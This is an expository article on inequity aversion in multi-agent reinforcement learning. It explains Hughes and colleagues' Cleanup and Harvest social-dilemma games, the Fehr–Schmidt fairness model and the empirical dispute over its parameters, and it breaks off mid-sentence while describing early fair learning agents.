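# Inequity aversion in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning

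## Social dilemmas and agents that learn by reward

Inequity aversion is a dislike of earning less, or more, than others do. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt wrote it as a formula that lowers a person's utility whenever their payoff differs from the payoffs of others. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) at the AI laboratory DeepMind built a version of the formula into software agents that learn by trial and error. They reported that groups of these agents learned to cooperate in two simple video games where otherwise identical selfish agents did not. Their field is called deep multi-agent reinforcement learning. "Deep" means that a neural network chooses each agent's actions, and "multi-agent" means that several agents learn at once in the same world.

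Hughes and colleagues start with a question from the social sciences: why do groups of people often cooperate where selfish learners do not, and can a model of human fairness close the gap? People store food together before a hard winter, repair irrigation channels every year and share fisheries without emptying them, although each person would do better by leaving the effort or restraint to others. Classical models of rational choice predict that such arrangements collapse, but the paper cites decades of fieldwork and laboratory experiments in which they often hold. Agents that learn only from their own reward tend to behave as the models predict.

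Fairness is only one candidate for what these agents lack. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) point out that people also bargain, build consensus and appeal to local officials. Their agents could do none of this. A taste for fairness is attractive to an engineer because it needs no language or institutions, only an extra term in the agent's reward.

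### Learning by reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and scoring the results. At each time step, the agent observes part of its environment and picks an action according to its policy, a rule that maps what it has observed to an action or to a probability for each action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The goal, as Murphy (2024) states it in *Reinforcement Learning*, is to find the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

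In practice most algorithms give later rewards less weight. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the return from time step $t$ as

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number above 0 and at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%. The games below last 1,000 steps. If greed now causes a shortage half a game later, the shortage hardly registers in the return. Discounting aside, the agent must also work out which of several hundred earlier actions brought the shortage about. This is the problem of credit assignment.

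Hughes and colleagues trained their agents with an actor-critic method that Mnih and colleagues had introduced. The actor is the policy. The critic is an estimate $V(s)$ of the value of a situation $s$, meaning the return that the agent can expect from there if it goes on behaving as it does now. The authors of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) put the division of labour simply: the actor chooses and the critic evaluates. An update begins with the agent acting for up to $k$ steps and collecting its rewards. The algorithm adds up these rewards with their discounts, adds the critic's estimate for the situation in which the agent has ended up, and subtracts the critic's estimate for the situation in which it began:

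$$A = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

This quantity, the advantage $A$, measures how much better or worse things went than the critic had forecast. The algorithm shifts the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; \theta)\, A$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $a_t$ is the action taken. This makes the action more probable in that situation if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The algorithm also moves the critic's forecast towards what happened. Subtracting the forecast reduces the noise in the learning signal. To make learning more stable, Mnih and colleagues ran many copies of an agent in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. Hughes and colleagues ran 24 copies.

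The learning method does not depend on where the reward comes from. A designer can define an intrinsic reward and add it to the extrinsic reward from the game, and the agent will learn to increase the sum.

### Several learners in one world

The usual model of an environment shared by several agents is a partially observable Markov game. It has a set of states, and each of its $N$ players has a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the players' actions. "Markov" means that this probability depends on nothing earlier. An observation function determines what each player can see of the state, and each player has its own reward function. The rewards need not add up to a constant, so all the players can gain or lose together.

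The simplest way to put learning agents into such a game is to train each one on its own observations and reward. These independent learners treat one another as part of the environment. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a kind of bounded rationality, since the agents do not reason about one another's learning. However, each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. A policy that earned high reward against the others' earlier policies may earn little against their current ones, and every agent can become more skilful while all of them earn less.

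### Fear, greed and the Schelling diagram

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member gains by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off if everyone does. For two players who each make one choice, to cooperate or to defect, four payoffs settle the matter. $R$ is the reward to each when both cooperate and $P$ the punishment to each when both defect. If one player defects against a cooperator, the defector gets $T$, the temptation, and the cooperator gets $S$, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

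1. $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
4. Either $T > R$, or $P > S$, or both.

The fourth condition gives players a motive to defect. The inequality $T > R$ is called greed, because a player earns more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating too. The inequality $P > S$ is called fear, because a player who expects the other to defect does better to defect as well. Both terms refer only to payoffs, not to feelings. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, still use the same conditions, written separately for each player so that the stakes can differ.

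Payoff tables grow unwieldy beyond two players, and so Perolat and colleagues turned to a device of the economist Thomas Schelling. A Schelling diagram has two lines. One shows what a player earns by cooperating and the other what the same player earns by defecting, both plotted against the number of other players who cooperate. With two players that number is 0 or 1, so each line has just two points. These are the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues give for three classic games:

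| Game | Cooperate, other defects | Defect, other defects | Cooperate, other cooperates | Defect, other cooperates | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Fear and greed |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Fear |
| Chicken | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Greed |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperator's line rises from 0 to 3 and the defector's line from 1 to 4, so a player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. The gap between the lines is fear at the left end, where the other player defects, and greed at the right end, where the other player cooperates. Both lines rise by three points, so a player who cooperates gives up one point and gives the other player three. Two selfish players will both defect and score 1 each, at the left end of the defector's line, although they would score 3 each, at the right end of the cooperator's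 line, if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

In the Stag Hunt, the payoff lines cross because defecting gives a higher payoff when the other player defects, and cooperating gives a higher payoff when the other player cooperates. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation are therefore both equilibria, and the difficulty is getting from the first to the second. In Chicken, the lines cross the other way because each player does better by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses, so at equilibrium one player cooperates and the other exploits them.

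Hughes and colleagues use the diagram to define a dilemma for any number of players $N$. When $\ell$ of the others cooperate, a player earns $C(\ell)$ by cooperating and $D(\ell)$ by defecting. A player must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, $C(N-1) > D(0)$, and more than a lone cooperator would, $C(N-1) > C(0)$. Defecting must also earn more than cooperating, $D(\ell) > C(\ell)$, when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. This definition omits the third of the two-player conditions.

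### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Leibo and colleagues argued in 2017 that cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies rather than single actions, that both come in degrees, and that an agent has to learn how to carry them out as well as which to prefer. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, labelled cooperative and defecting, whose long-run payoffs against each other satisfy the four conditions above. To estimate those payoffs, they trained agents under conditions that produced either cooperators or defectors, had the trained agents play each other, and averaged the scores.

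Leibo and colleagues trained agents in two small games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce and seldom where they were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both earn more if they are close together at the kill. The researchers found Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in both games, but a payoff table leaves out how much skill each choice takes. Larger neural networks made agents more prone to defect in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and less so in Wolfpack, where hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone.

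Agents in Gathering that discounted the future less defected more, which was also surprising. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because attacking a rival takes time now but lets the agent gather undisturbed later. In overfishing, the gain is immediate and the damage comes later, and the 2018 work by Hughes and colleagues deals with such cases. They call a sequential social dilemma intertemporal if a defecting policy earns the most over the next few steps, whatever policies the other agents follow. Credit assignment is especially hard in these games because an agent gets evidence for defecting at once, but evidence against it only after many other things have happened.

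### Cleanup and Harvest

Intertemporal dilemmas come in two broad kinds, and Hughes and colleagues built one game for each. In a public-goods dilemma, individuals must make a personal sacrifice to provide something everyone can use, while in a commons dilemma they must hold back from using up a shared resource. Both games have five agents on a flat grid, and each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 squares. Agents can move, turn and fire, and they earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat.

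Cleanup is the public-goods game. Apples grow in a field supplied with water by a distant river. On each step, waste enters the river with probability 0.5 until the river is saturated, with waste covering 40% of it. The apple growth rate falls linearly as waste builds up and reaches zero at saturation. (A formula in the supplement, 0.125 times the saturation, would make apples grow fastest in the dirtiest water if read literally, but only the rule in the main text makes sense for the game.) An episode begins with the river already past saturation, so no apples grow and no agent earns anything until someone cleans. Agents can remove waste with a cleaning beam, but they have to leave the field to use it, and those who stay behind eat the apples that the cleaning produces.

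Harvest is the commons game. Whether an eaten apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of the spot, counting moves along the grid:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

An agent that takes every apple in a patch destroys the patch for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. If it leaves a few, it can return for more, provided other agents have not taken the rest. Cooperation requires effort in Cleanup and restraint in Harvest, and this difference matters a good deal for which kind of inequity aversion helps.

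Agents in both games can also punish each other with a fining beam. A hit takes 1 unit of reward from the agent that fired and 50 from the agent it hit, which is as much as fifty apples give. A miss has no penalty.

Hughes and colleagues had to estimate the lines of the Schelling diagrams by experiment to check that the two games are social dilemmas. In Harvest, they produced cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they produced defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small share of the group's reward. The resulting diagrams met the conditions for a social dilemma. This is good evidence but not the proof the paper claims, because the diagrams show the payoffs of policies the experimenters induced, and nobody can list every policy such a game allows.

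### Measuring how a group does

An agent's return measures how well it is doing in a single-player game, but no single number does this for a group. Perolat and colleagues proposed several metrics, most of which Hughes and colleagues adopted. Let $R^i$ now be the undiscounted sum of rewards that agent $i$ earns in an episode.

Collective return is the total extrinsic reward of the group, $\sum_i R^i$. (Both papers divide it by the length of the episode.) Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

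$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$$

The equality measure equals 1 when all agents earn the same. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that eats at a steady pace scores about 100 if it finishes all the food in the first 200 steps, and about 500 if it keeps eating for 1,000 steps.

Later work often adds Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' returns, $(R^1 \times R^2 \times \dots \times R^N)^{1/N}$. If four agents earn 100 each and a fifth earns nothing, their collective return is 400 and their equality is a fairly high 0.8, but their Nash welfare is 0. Five agents with 80 each have the same collective return, an equality of 1 and a Nash welfare of 80. Equality alone is a poor guide, because five agents who earn one apple each also score 1. An agent that others fine repeatedly can finish an episode with a negative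 return, and neither the Gini coefficient nor the geometric mean works properly with negative values.

### How selfish learners fare

Perolat and colleagues had already studied independent learners in a forerunner of Harvest. Some of their experiments had twelve players, and the beam removed its target from the game for 25 steps instead of reducing its reward. At first the agents moved at random, and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes, they had learned to collect apples efficiently and began to deplete the supply. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting randomly, and the apples ran out about halfway through each episode.

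Then, from around episode 1,500, the apples recovered. The agents had learned to shoot each other rather than to show restraint, and with some players always out of the game, fewer were left to eat the apples. In a separate experiment where only one agent had the beam, that agent drove the others out of a territory and harvested it sustainably. Selfish learners can therefore end up preserving a commons if the rules let them exclude one another. The fining beam in Harvest doesn't let them do this, since an agent that has just lost 50 points stays on the map and can go on eating. The selfish actor-critic agents that Hughes and colleagues used as their baseline found no socially good outcome in either game.

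The problem has persisted since those experiments, despite better algorithms. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine social-dilemma games to run quickly on graphics processors. They trained independent learners with proximal policy optimisation, a newer actor-critic method that limits how far a single update can move the policy. Their versions of the two games have seven agents, each with a view of 11 by 11 squares, and apples in the harvest games grow back more slowly than in the 2018 versions, so the scores are not directly comparable with the older ones. When each agent learned from its own reward, the mean return was 0 in Clean Up and 67 in the open version of Harvest.

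When all agents received one common reward, the same algorithm in the same games yielded 970 in Clean Up and 420 in open Harvest. The networks could therefore learn to clean a river or spare an apple tree, but their incentives had stopped them. Guo and colleagues' Schelling diagrams point to different obstacles in the two games. The obstacle in Clean Up is greed, because at least three agents must clean before any apples grow, and once enough of them do, a free-rider earns more than a cleaner. In open Harvest it is fear, because a single defector can ruin the others' returns by eating the last apple in each patch.

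Hughes and colleagues reject a common reward as a baseline, even if it works without a model of fairness, because it assumes away what they want to explain, which is how cooperation arises among individuals with interests of their own. They also object that an agent rewarded for everyone's success gets credit for rewards it did nothing to bring about, and that a designer may not have access to everyone's rewards. The objection about access also applies to inequity aversion, since an agent cannot compare rewards it does not know. Newer data from Guo and colleagues support the objection about credit. They also tried partial sharing, and agents in Clean Up did best, at 1,780, when a reward to another agent was worth half as much to the learner as a reward of its own. Full sharing gave only 970, although the runs varied widely.

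## The Fehr–Schmidt model of fairness in one-shot games

Game theory predicts what players will do from what they want and what they know. Economists have usually assumed that players want only money for themselves and reason faultlessly about how to get it. Behavioural game theory revises these assumptions to fit how people actually play, mostly in laboratory experiments where anonymous strangers make choices for real money. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) changes only the assumption about what players want. Its players still reason faultlessly, but some of them also care how their earnings compare with everyone else's.

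### What the model had to explain

People looked fair in some experiments and selfish in others. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would take any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer next to nothing. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71% of offers lay between 40% and 50% of the sum, and only about 4% were below 20%. Responders often refused low offers. The pattern held in Indonesia even when the sum was worth three months' income.

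Proposers in the ultimatum game might make generous offers simply because they fear a refusal. The dictator game removes that fear, because the recipient must accept whatever the other player gives. Robert Forsythe and colleagues found that about 20% of dictators gave nothing, another 20% gave half, and the rest gave something in between.

In the public-goods game, a laboratory version of a public-goods dilemma, each player keeps some tokens and puts the rest into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays a return $a$ to each player, including those who put in nothing. The return is less than 1, so a contributor loses money on each token, but the group gains. People appear selfish in this game when they cannot punish one another. In the final rounds of the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt tabulated, 73% of 1,042 subjects contributed nothing. But when Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let subjects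 pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing who had contributed, about 80% contributed everything in the final round. Without punishment, the same subjects had mostly contributed little or nothing. The option to punish should not change how selfish players behave in the final round, because punishing costs money and there are no later rounds in which they could benefit from it.

A theory of fairness also had to explain why some market experiments produced very unequal outcomes. Alvin Roth and colleagues had nine proposers compete to make a deal with a single responder. In all four countries where they ran the experiment, the responder was getting the whole sum after five or six rounds, although people in the same countries made fairly even offers in the ultimatum game.

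To solve the puzzle, Fehr and Schmidt proposed that populations contain both selfish and fair-minded people, and that the rules of a game determine which type controls the outcome. Altruism does not solve it, because an altruist would never refuse an offer when refusing leaves both players with nothing.

### The utility function

Let $x_i$ be the money that player $i$ earns in a game with $N$ players. The player's utility is

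$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(x_i - x_j, 0)$$

The first sum adds up the amounts by which others are ahead of player $i$, and $\alpha_i$ weights the player's aversion to being behind. The second sum adds up the amounts by which player $i$ is ahead, and $\beta_i$ weights the aversion to being ahead. Dividing by $N-1$ stops fairness from counting for more in larger groups. Players compare others' payoffs only with their own, so a player is indifferent to how two richer players divide a fixed amount, provided both stay richer.

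Fehr and Schmidt restrict the weights to $0 \le \beta_i < 1$ and $\beta_i \le \alpha_i$. The second restriction means that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, and they support it with survey evidence from George Loewenstein and colleagues. In a two-player game, a player who is ahead with $\beta = 0.5$ is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, since the gift closes the gap by two dollars. With $\beta = 1$, the player would burn a dollar just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They set no upper limit on $\alpha$. A player who is behind with $\alpha = 4$ will give up a dollar if this costs the other player at least \$1.25. Fehr and Schmidt accept that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make $\beta$ negative, but leave them out because they hardly change the outcomes of these games.

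The ultimatum game now works out as follows. A responder offered a share $s$ below one half would end up behind by $1-2s$, so accepting is worth $s - \alpha(1-2s)$ and refusing is worth 0. The responder refuses if

$$s < \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the responder rejects any offer below a third of the sum, and with $\alpha = 4$ any offer below four ninths. Proposers with $\beta$ above 0.5 offer half because they prefer an equal split. The others offer the least they think the responder will accept.

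In the market game, a fair-minded proposer cannot prevent an unequal result, because some rival will make a better offer. Since the result will be unequal anyway, each proposer would rather benefit from it than let a rival benefit, so even those with high inequity weights outbid one another until the responder gets everything. The model fits the dictator game less well. Because its penalties are linear, it predicts that a dictator gives half if $\beta$ exceeds 0.5 and nothing if it is lower, but most of Forsythe's dictators did neither. Fehr and Schmidt could have fixed this by making the penalty for each extra dollar of lead larger than the last, but they kept the simpler formula and accepted the error.

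### One selfish player among four

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and each token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If everyone contributes everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player gets 32. A lone defector keeps 20 tokens and gets 24 from the pot, for a total of 44, while the other three get 24 each. The defector is 20 ahead of each of them, so the defector's utility is $44 - 20\beta$. This is greater than the 32 from contributing only if $\beta$ is below 0.6.

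Cooperation requires a weaker sense of fairness when the return is higher. At a return of 0.7 tokens, the threshold for $\beta$ falls to 0.3. A player with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$ is well above that threshold and should therefore cooperate. The table gives this player's earnings and then utilities, the values that a Schelling diagram would plot.

| Others who contribute | Money from contributing | Money from defecting | Utility from contributing | Utility from defecting |
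|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 20 | −6 | 20 |
| 1 | 28 | 34 | 14.7 | 30 |
| 2 | 42 | 48 | 35.3 | 40 |
| 3 | 56 | 62 | 56 | 50 |

Defecting always earns a player 6 tokens more than contributing, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But with inequity aversion, a player gets more utility from contributing if all three others contribute, so the greed motive for defecting is gone. The fear motive, though, is stronger, because contributing alone now leaves a player 26 worse off than defecting, instead of 6. Inequity aversion has turned the game into a Stag Hunt, which has a good equilibrium, where everyone contributes, and a bad one, where everyone defects.

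If one of the four players is selfish and certain to defect, each of the others can have at most two fellow contributors. In that row, contributing is worth 35.3 and defecting 40, so a fair-minded player defects. The remaining two are then in the row above, where contributing looks even worse, and everyone ends up with 20 tokens. If the three had kept contributing, they would have earned 42 each, and the free-rider 62. One selfish player is enough to stop three people who want to cooperate from doing so, in large part because they dislike being behind.

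Fehr and Schmidt prove a general version. A player with $a + \beta_i < 1$ contributes nothing, whatever the others do. Let $k$ be the number of such players. If

$$\frac{k}{N-1} > \frac{a}{2}$$

then the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. Cooperation among the rest is possible if every remaining player $j$ satisfies

$$\frac{k}{N-1} < \frac{a + \beta_j - 1}{\alpha_j + \beta_j}$$

In that case there are equilibria in which the $k$ free-riders give nothing and the others all give the same amount, which can be anything up to their full endowment. A higher $\alpha_j$ makes the right-hand side smaller, so cooperation is harder to sustain among people who hate being exploited.

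In the example, cooperation fails because $k/(N-1)$ is 1/3, which exceeds the second condition's right-hand side of about 0.19. The first condition does not apply, because 1/3 is slightly less than 0.35. Three players could therefore cooperate despite the free-rider, but only if each had a $\beta$ above 0.9 and an $\alpha$ barely larger than $\beta$. At a return of 0.5 or less, which covers nearly all the experiments in Fehr and Schmidt's table, one selfish player in a group of four rules out cooperation regardless of the other players' weights.

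These results concern the behavior players settle into. In Fehr and Gächter's game without punishment, contributions fell steadily from round to round, and Fehr and Schmidt say their model cannot explain this decline.

### Punishment by people who dislike being behind

Punishment adds a second stage, in which each player sees the contributions and can then take tokens away from any other player, at a cost of $c < 1$ tokens for each token taken. A free-rider has more tokens than the contributors, so a contributor with a high enough $\alpha$ will pay to reduce the free-rider's tokens.

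In the first example, the return is 0.4 and the punishment cost is 0.2. When one player defects, that player has 44 tokens and the others have 24 each. If one contributor has $\alpha = 4$ and the other two will not punish anyone, that contributor, the enforcer, pays 5 tokens to take 25 from the defector, which leaves both with 19. The enforcer's utility rises from about −2.7 to 5.7, even though the enforcer is now 5 tokens behind the two bystanders. The defector would have had 32 by contributing, so a selfish player who foresees the punishment contributes from the start, and no punishment is needed.

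Fehr and Schmidt call such people "conditionally cooperative enforcers". They must be willing to contribute when others do, so $a + \beta_i \ge 1$, and their threat to punish must be credible. If there are $m$ enforcers and everyone else is purely selfish, the threat is credible when

$$c < \frac{\alpha_i}{(N-1)(1+\alpha_i) - (m-1)(\alpha_i+\beta_i)}$$

for each enforcer. In the example, a lone enforcer needs an $\alpha$ above 1.5. With two enforcers who both have $\beta = 0.6$, an $\alpha$ above 0.8 is enough, since they share the cost and neither falls behind the other.

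A strong aversion to being behind therefore undermines cooperation in the game without punishment but sustains it in the game with punishment. This is the best evidence for Fehr and Schmidt's claim that the rules of a game determine whether selfish or fair-minded people control the outcome. However, when the conditions for full contribution hold in the punishment game, every lower level of contribution, including zero, is also an equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt expect people to settle on full contribution because it is efficient and treats everyone alike, which is plausible but does not follow from the utility function.

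### How averse are people?

Fehr and Schmidt estimated the weights from the ultimatum game, inferring $\alpha$ from the offers that responders refuse and $\beta$ from the offers that proposers make.

| $\alpha$ | People | Smallest offer accepted | $\beta$ | People | Offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | any | 0 | 30% | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | 0.25 | 30% | 4/9 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 0.6 | 40% | 1/2 |
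| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | | | |

Even a purely selfish proposer offers a third, because 90% of these responders will accept it. Fehr and Schmidt then checked the distribution against the other games. In a typical public-goods game with four players, cooperation needs all four to have $\beta = 0.6$, which happens in fewer than 3% of randomly drawn groups. They calculated that 61% of groups would contain enough enforcers to sustain cooperation if players could punish each other. The model correctly predicts that punishment increases cooperation, but people cooperated more than it predicted in both games.

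The second figure depends on two assumptions that the ultimatum game cannot support. The first is that people who offer half have a $\beta$ of 0.6, although their offers show only that it is above 0.5. A value of 0.55 would fit the offers equally well, but with the return of 0.4 in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, $a + \beta$ would then be 0.95 and nobody would qualify as an enforcer. The second, which Fehr and Schmidt made for simplicity, is that the people with the highest $\alpha$ also have the highest $\beta$.

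The use of these numbers led to a long and bad-tempered dispute. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the literature on inequity aversion as a case study to argue that the field should tighten its standards. They accused Fehr and Schmidt of claiming more than the data supported and of changing the weights when new data came in. Three later papers on employment contracts and property rights had indeed used a different distribution, in which 60% of people are selfish and 40% have $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.6$.

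Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied in *On Inequity Aversion* before the critique appeared in print. They said that they had never claimed to have found the only distribution that fits, and that they had called the test crude in 1999. They had reduced four types to two because the contract games were too laborious to solve otherwise, and had used the same two types in all three papers. In one of the contract games, the simplified model predicted an average effort of 5.4 against an observed 5.2, but an average bonus of 6.2 against an observed 10.4. They conceded that the model does less well with individuals than with averages. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, sided with them and called the critique deeply flawed. In a rejoinder under their original title, Binmore and Shaked answered that neither pair had challenged any of their factual claims.

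Fehr and Schmidt's defence is a fair account of what they wrote in 1999, but it gives readers less reason to rely on the table. The table lists only one of many sets of weights that would fit the ultimatum game, and nobody had measured $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the same people.

In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had 72 students play four two-player games, with no feedback between games, and could work out both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for 61 of them. They calculated $\alpha$ from the smallest offer a student would accept in an ultimatum game over £20. For $\beta$, each student chose repeatedly between an equal split, which ranged from £0 to £20 each, and keeping £20 while the other player got nothing. A student who was indifferent at £12 each, for instance, would give up £8 for equality and has a $\beta$ of 0.4.

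The distribution of $\alpha$ was close to the 1999 table. The $\beta$ values were somewhat higher, with 56% of students at 0.5 or above instead of 40%. However, the two weights were uncorrelated (a rank correlation of −0.03), and 23 of the 61 students had an $\alpha$ below their $\beta$, which Fehr and Schmidt had ruled out. The lack of correlation matters for the punishment result, because if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are drawn independently from the 1999 table, the share of groups with enough enforcers falls from 61% to about 24%.

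Blanco and colleagues then used each student's weights to predict what that student would do in the other games. Their public-goods game had a return of 0.7, so anyone with $\beta$ below 0.3 should have contributed nothing. Of the 20 such students, 13 contributed anyway, although the total number of students who contributed nothing, 17, was close to 20. In the ultimatum game, all 33 students with $\beta$ above 0.5 should have offered half, but only 18 did. The model got the totals roughly right but many of the individuals wrong. Blanco and colleagues suspect that it picks up different motives in different games, and that these motives are not correlated within individuals.

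The broadest evidence on the weights comes from *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), which pools 289 estimates from 40 articles. It estimates a mean $\alpha$ of 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and a mean $\beta$ of 0.331 (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396). The 1999 table implies a mean $\alpha$ of 0.85, nearly twice the pooled estimate, and a mean $\beta$ of 0.315, which is close to the pooled estimate.

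People are averse to inequality on average, but the estimates often violate the restrictions that Fehr and Schmidt set in 1999. About 40% of the estimates of $\alpha$ were zero or negative. Where researchers had estimated both weights, $\alpha$ was the larger in only about 40% of cases, and the two were again uncorrelated. When Nunnari and Pozzi corrected for possible publication bias, which they did not think was a serious problem, the means became 0.340 for $\alpha$ and 0.400 for $\beta$, reversing their order. The estimates also depend on the task. Games against other people yield a higher $\alpha$ and a lower $\beta$ than choices made alone. It is therefore risky to carry a value from one setting to another, and designers have no standard human value to copy.

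### Efficiency, averages and intentions

Some of the misfit may come from motives the formula leaves out. Suppose you have £10, another person has £15, and you can give that person £5 more at no cost to yourself. Anyone with a positive $\alpha$ would refuse, because the gift widens the gap. Someone who cares about efficiency, meaning everyone's total earnings, would agree. A third possible motive is maximin, the wish to raise the payoff of whoever has least. It often leads to the same choice as inequity aversion, so the two are easy to confuse.

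Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel tested these motives against one another in simple distribution experiments in 2004. Blanco and colleagues cite this study and a 2002 study by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin as evidence that people sometimes put a positive value on the income of someone richer than themselves, at least when no strategy is involved. The debate that followed was partly about whether economics students behave differently from others in such experiments. By 2009, Fehr and Schmidt accepted that their model left out several motives, including a desire to raise the group's overall welfare.

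Charness and Rabin's theory makes room for it. A two-player formula that later researchers based partly on their work shows how the theories relate:

$$U_i = (1-w)\,x_i + w\,x_j$$

Here $w$ is the weight that player $i$ puts on the other player's payoff, and it can depend on who is ahead. Under inequity aversion, $w$ equals $\beta$ when player $i$ is ahead and $-\alpha$ when player $i$ is behind. A player who cares about efficiency has a positive $w$ in both positions. The weight can also depend on how kindly the other player has behaved.

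Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels developed a closely related model at about the same time as the 1999 model. In theirs, people compare their own payoff with the group's average rather than with each other person's. This changes the model's predictions about punishment. When one defector has 44 tokens and three contributors have 24 each, the average is 29. A contributor can close the gap to the average by punishing anyone, so the model doesn't explain why they would single out the defector. But Fehr and Gächter's subjects mostly punished defectors. Fehr and Schmidt made this objection, which is a good one, though they allowed that the average may be the right comparison in other settings.

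Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher's theory of reciprocity departs further from the 1999 model. It builds on earlier work by Rabin, in which people repay kind intentions with kindness and hostile ones with harm, and judge intentions partly by how fair the action's result is. In an experiment that Sally Blount published in 1995, responders in an ultimatum game knew whether a person or a random device had chosen the offer. Some refused low offers even from the device, which fits a plain dislike of inequality. But responders demanded more when a person had made the offer, although the payoffs were the same. Fehr and Schmidt reply that $\alpha$ can represent both dislike of inequality and reciprocity as long as a person makes the offers. Their formula uses only the payoffs. They deliberately left out intentions because modelling them requires tracking each player's beliefs about the others' motives,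 and Rabin's original version worked only for two players.

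## Extending the model to rewards spread over time

The Fehr–Schmidt utility is calculated from one final payoff per player. In a laboratory game, these payoffs are known as soon as everyone has chosen, but agents in Cleanup and Harvest earn apples one at a time over 1,000 steps. Researchers had been building fairness into learning agents since about 2001, mostly in games too small for this problem to arise.

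### Fair learners before 2018

Nowé, Parent and Verbeeck (2001), in *Social Agents Playing a Periodical Policy*, studied games in which players compete but the group does only as well as its poorest member. Such a game can have several Nash equilibria that favour different players, and ordinary learners may settle on one that suits only some of them. The agents in this study learned to equalise their payoffs by playing one equilibrium for a while and then switching to another. In Chicken, for example, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 points each, whereas a single equilibrium gives 4 to one player and 1 to the other.

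Verbeeck, Parent and Nowé (2003) applied the idea to a simple job-scheduling game in *Homo Egualis Reinforcement Learning Agents for Load Balancing*. *Homo egualis* is a name for a person with Fehr–Schmidt preferences. Payoffs came late because jobs arrived at random and processors took varying times to finish them. The agents still found a fair rotation, although they only occasionally told one another how well they were doing. With small jobs, they needed no communication. *Exploring selfish reinforcement learning in repeated games with stochastic rewards* (Verbeeck, Nowé and colleagues, 2007) describes a later algorithm that also balanced the load of real parallel programs.

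These agents pursued equal payoffs without computing the Fehr–Schmidt utility. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, put the formula itself into the learner. Each of their agents had to learn one number, its request for a share of 100 units. It kept a bell curve over possible requests, with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. In every round it tried both the mean request and a random draw $x$ from the curve, and the rules of the game determined what each request would earn. The program converted these earnings into utilities $u$, usually with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.3$, and then adjusted the mean:

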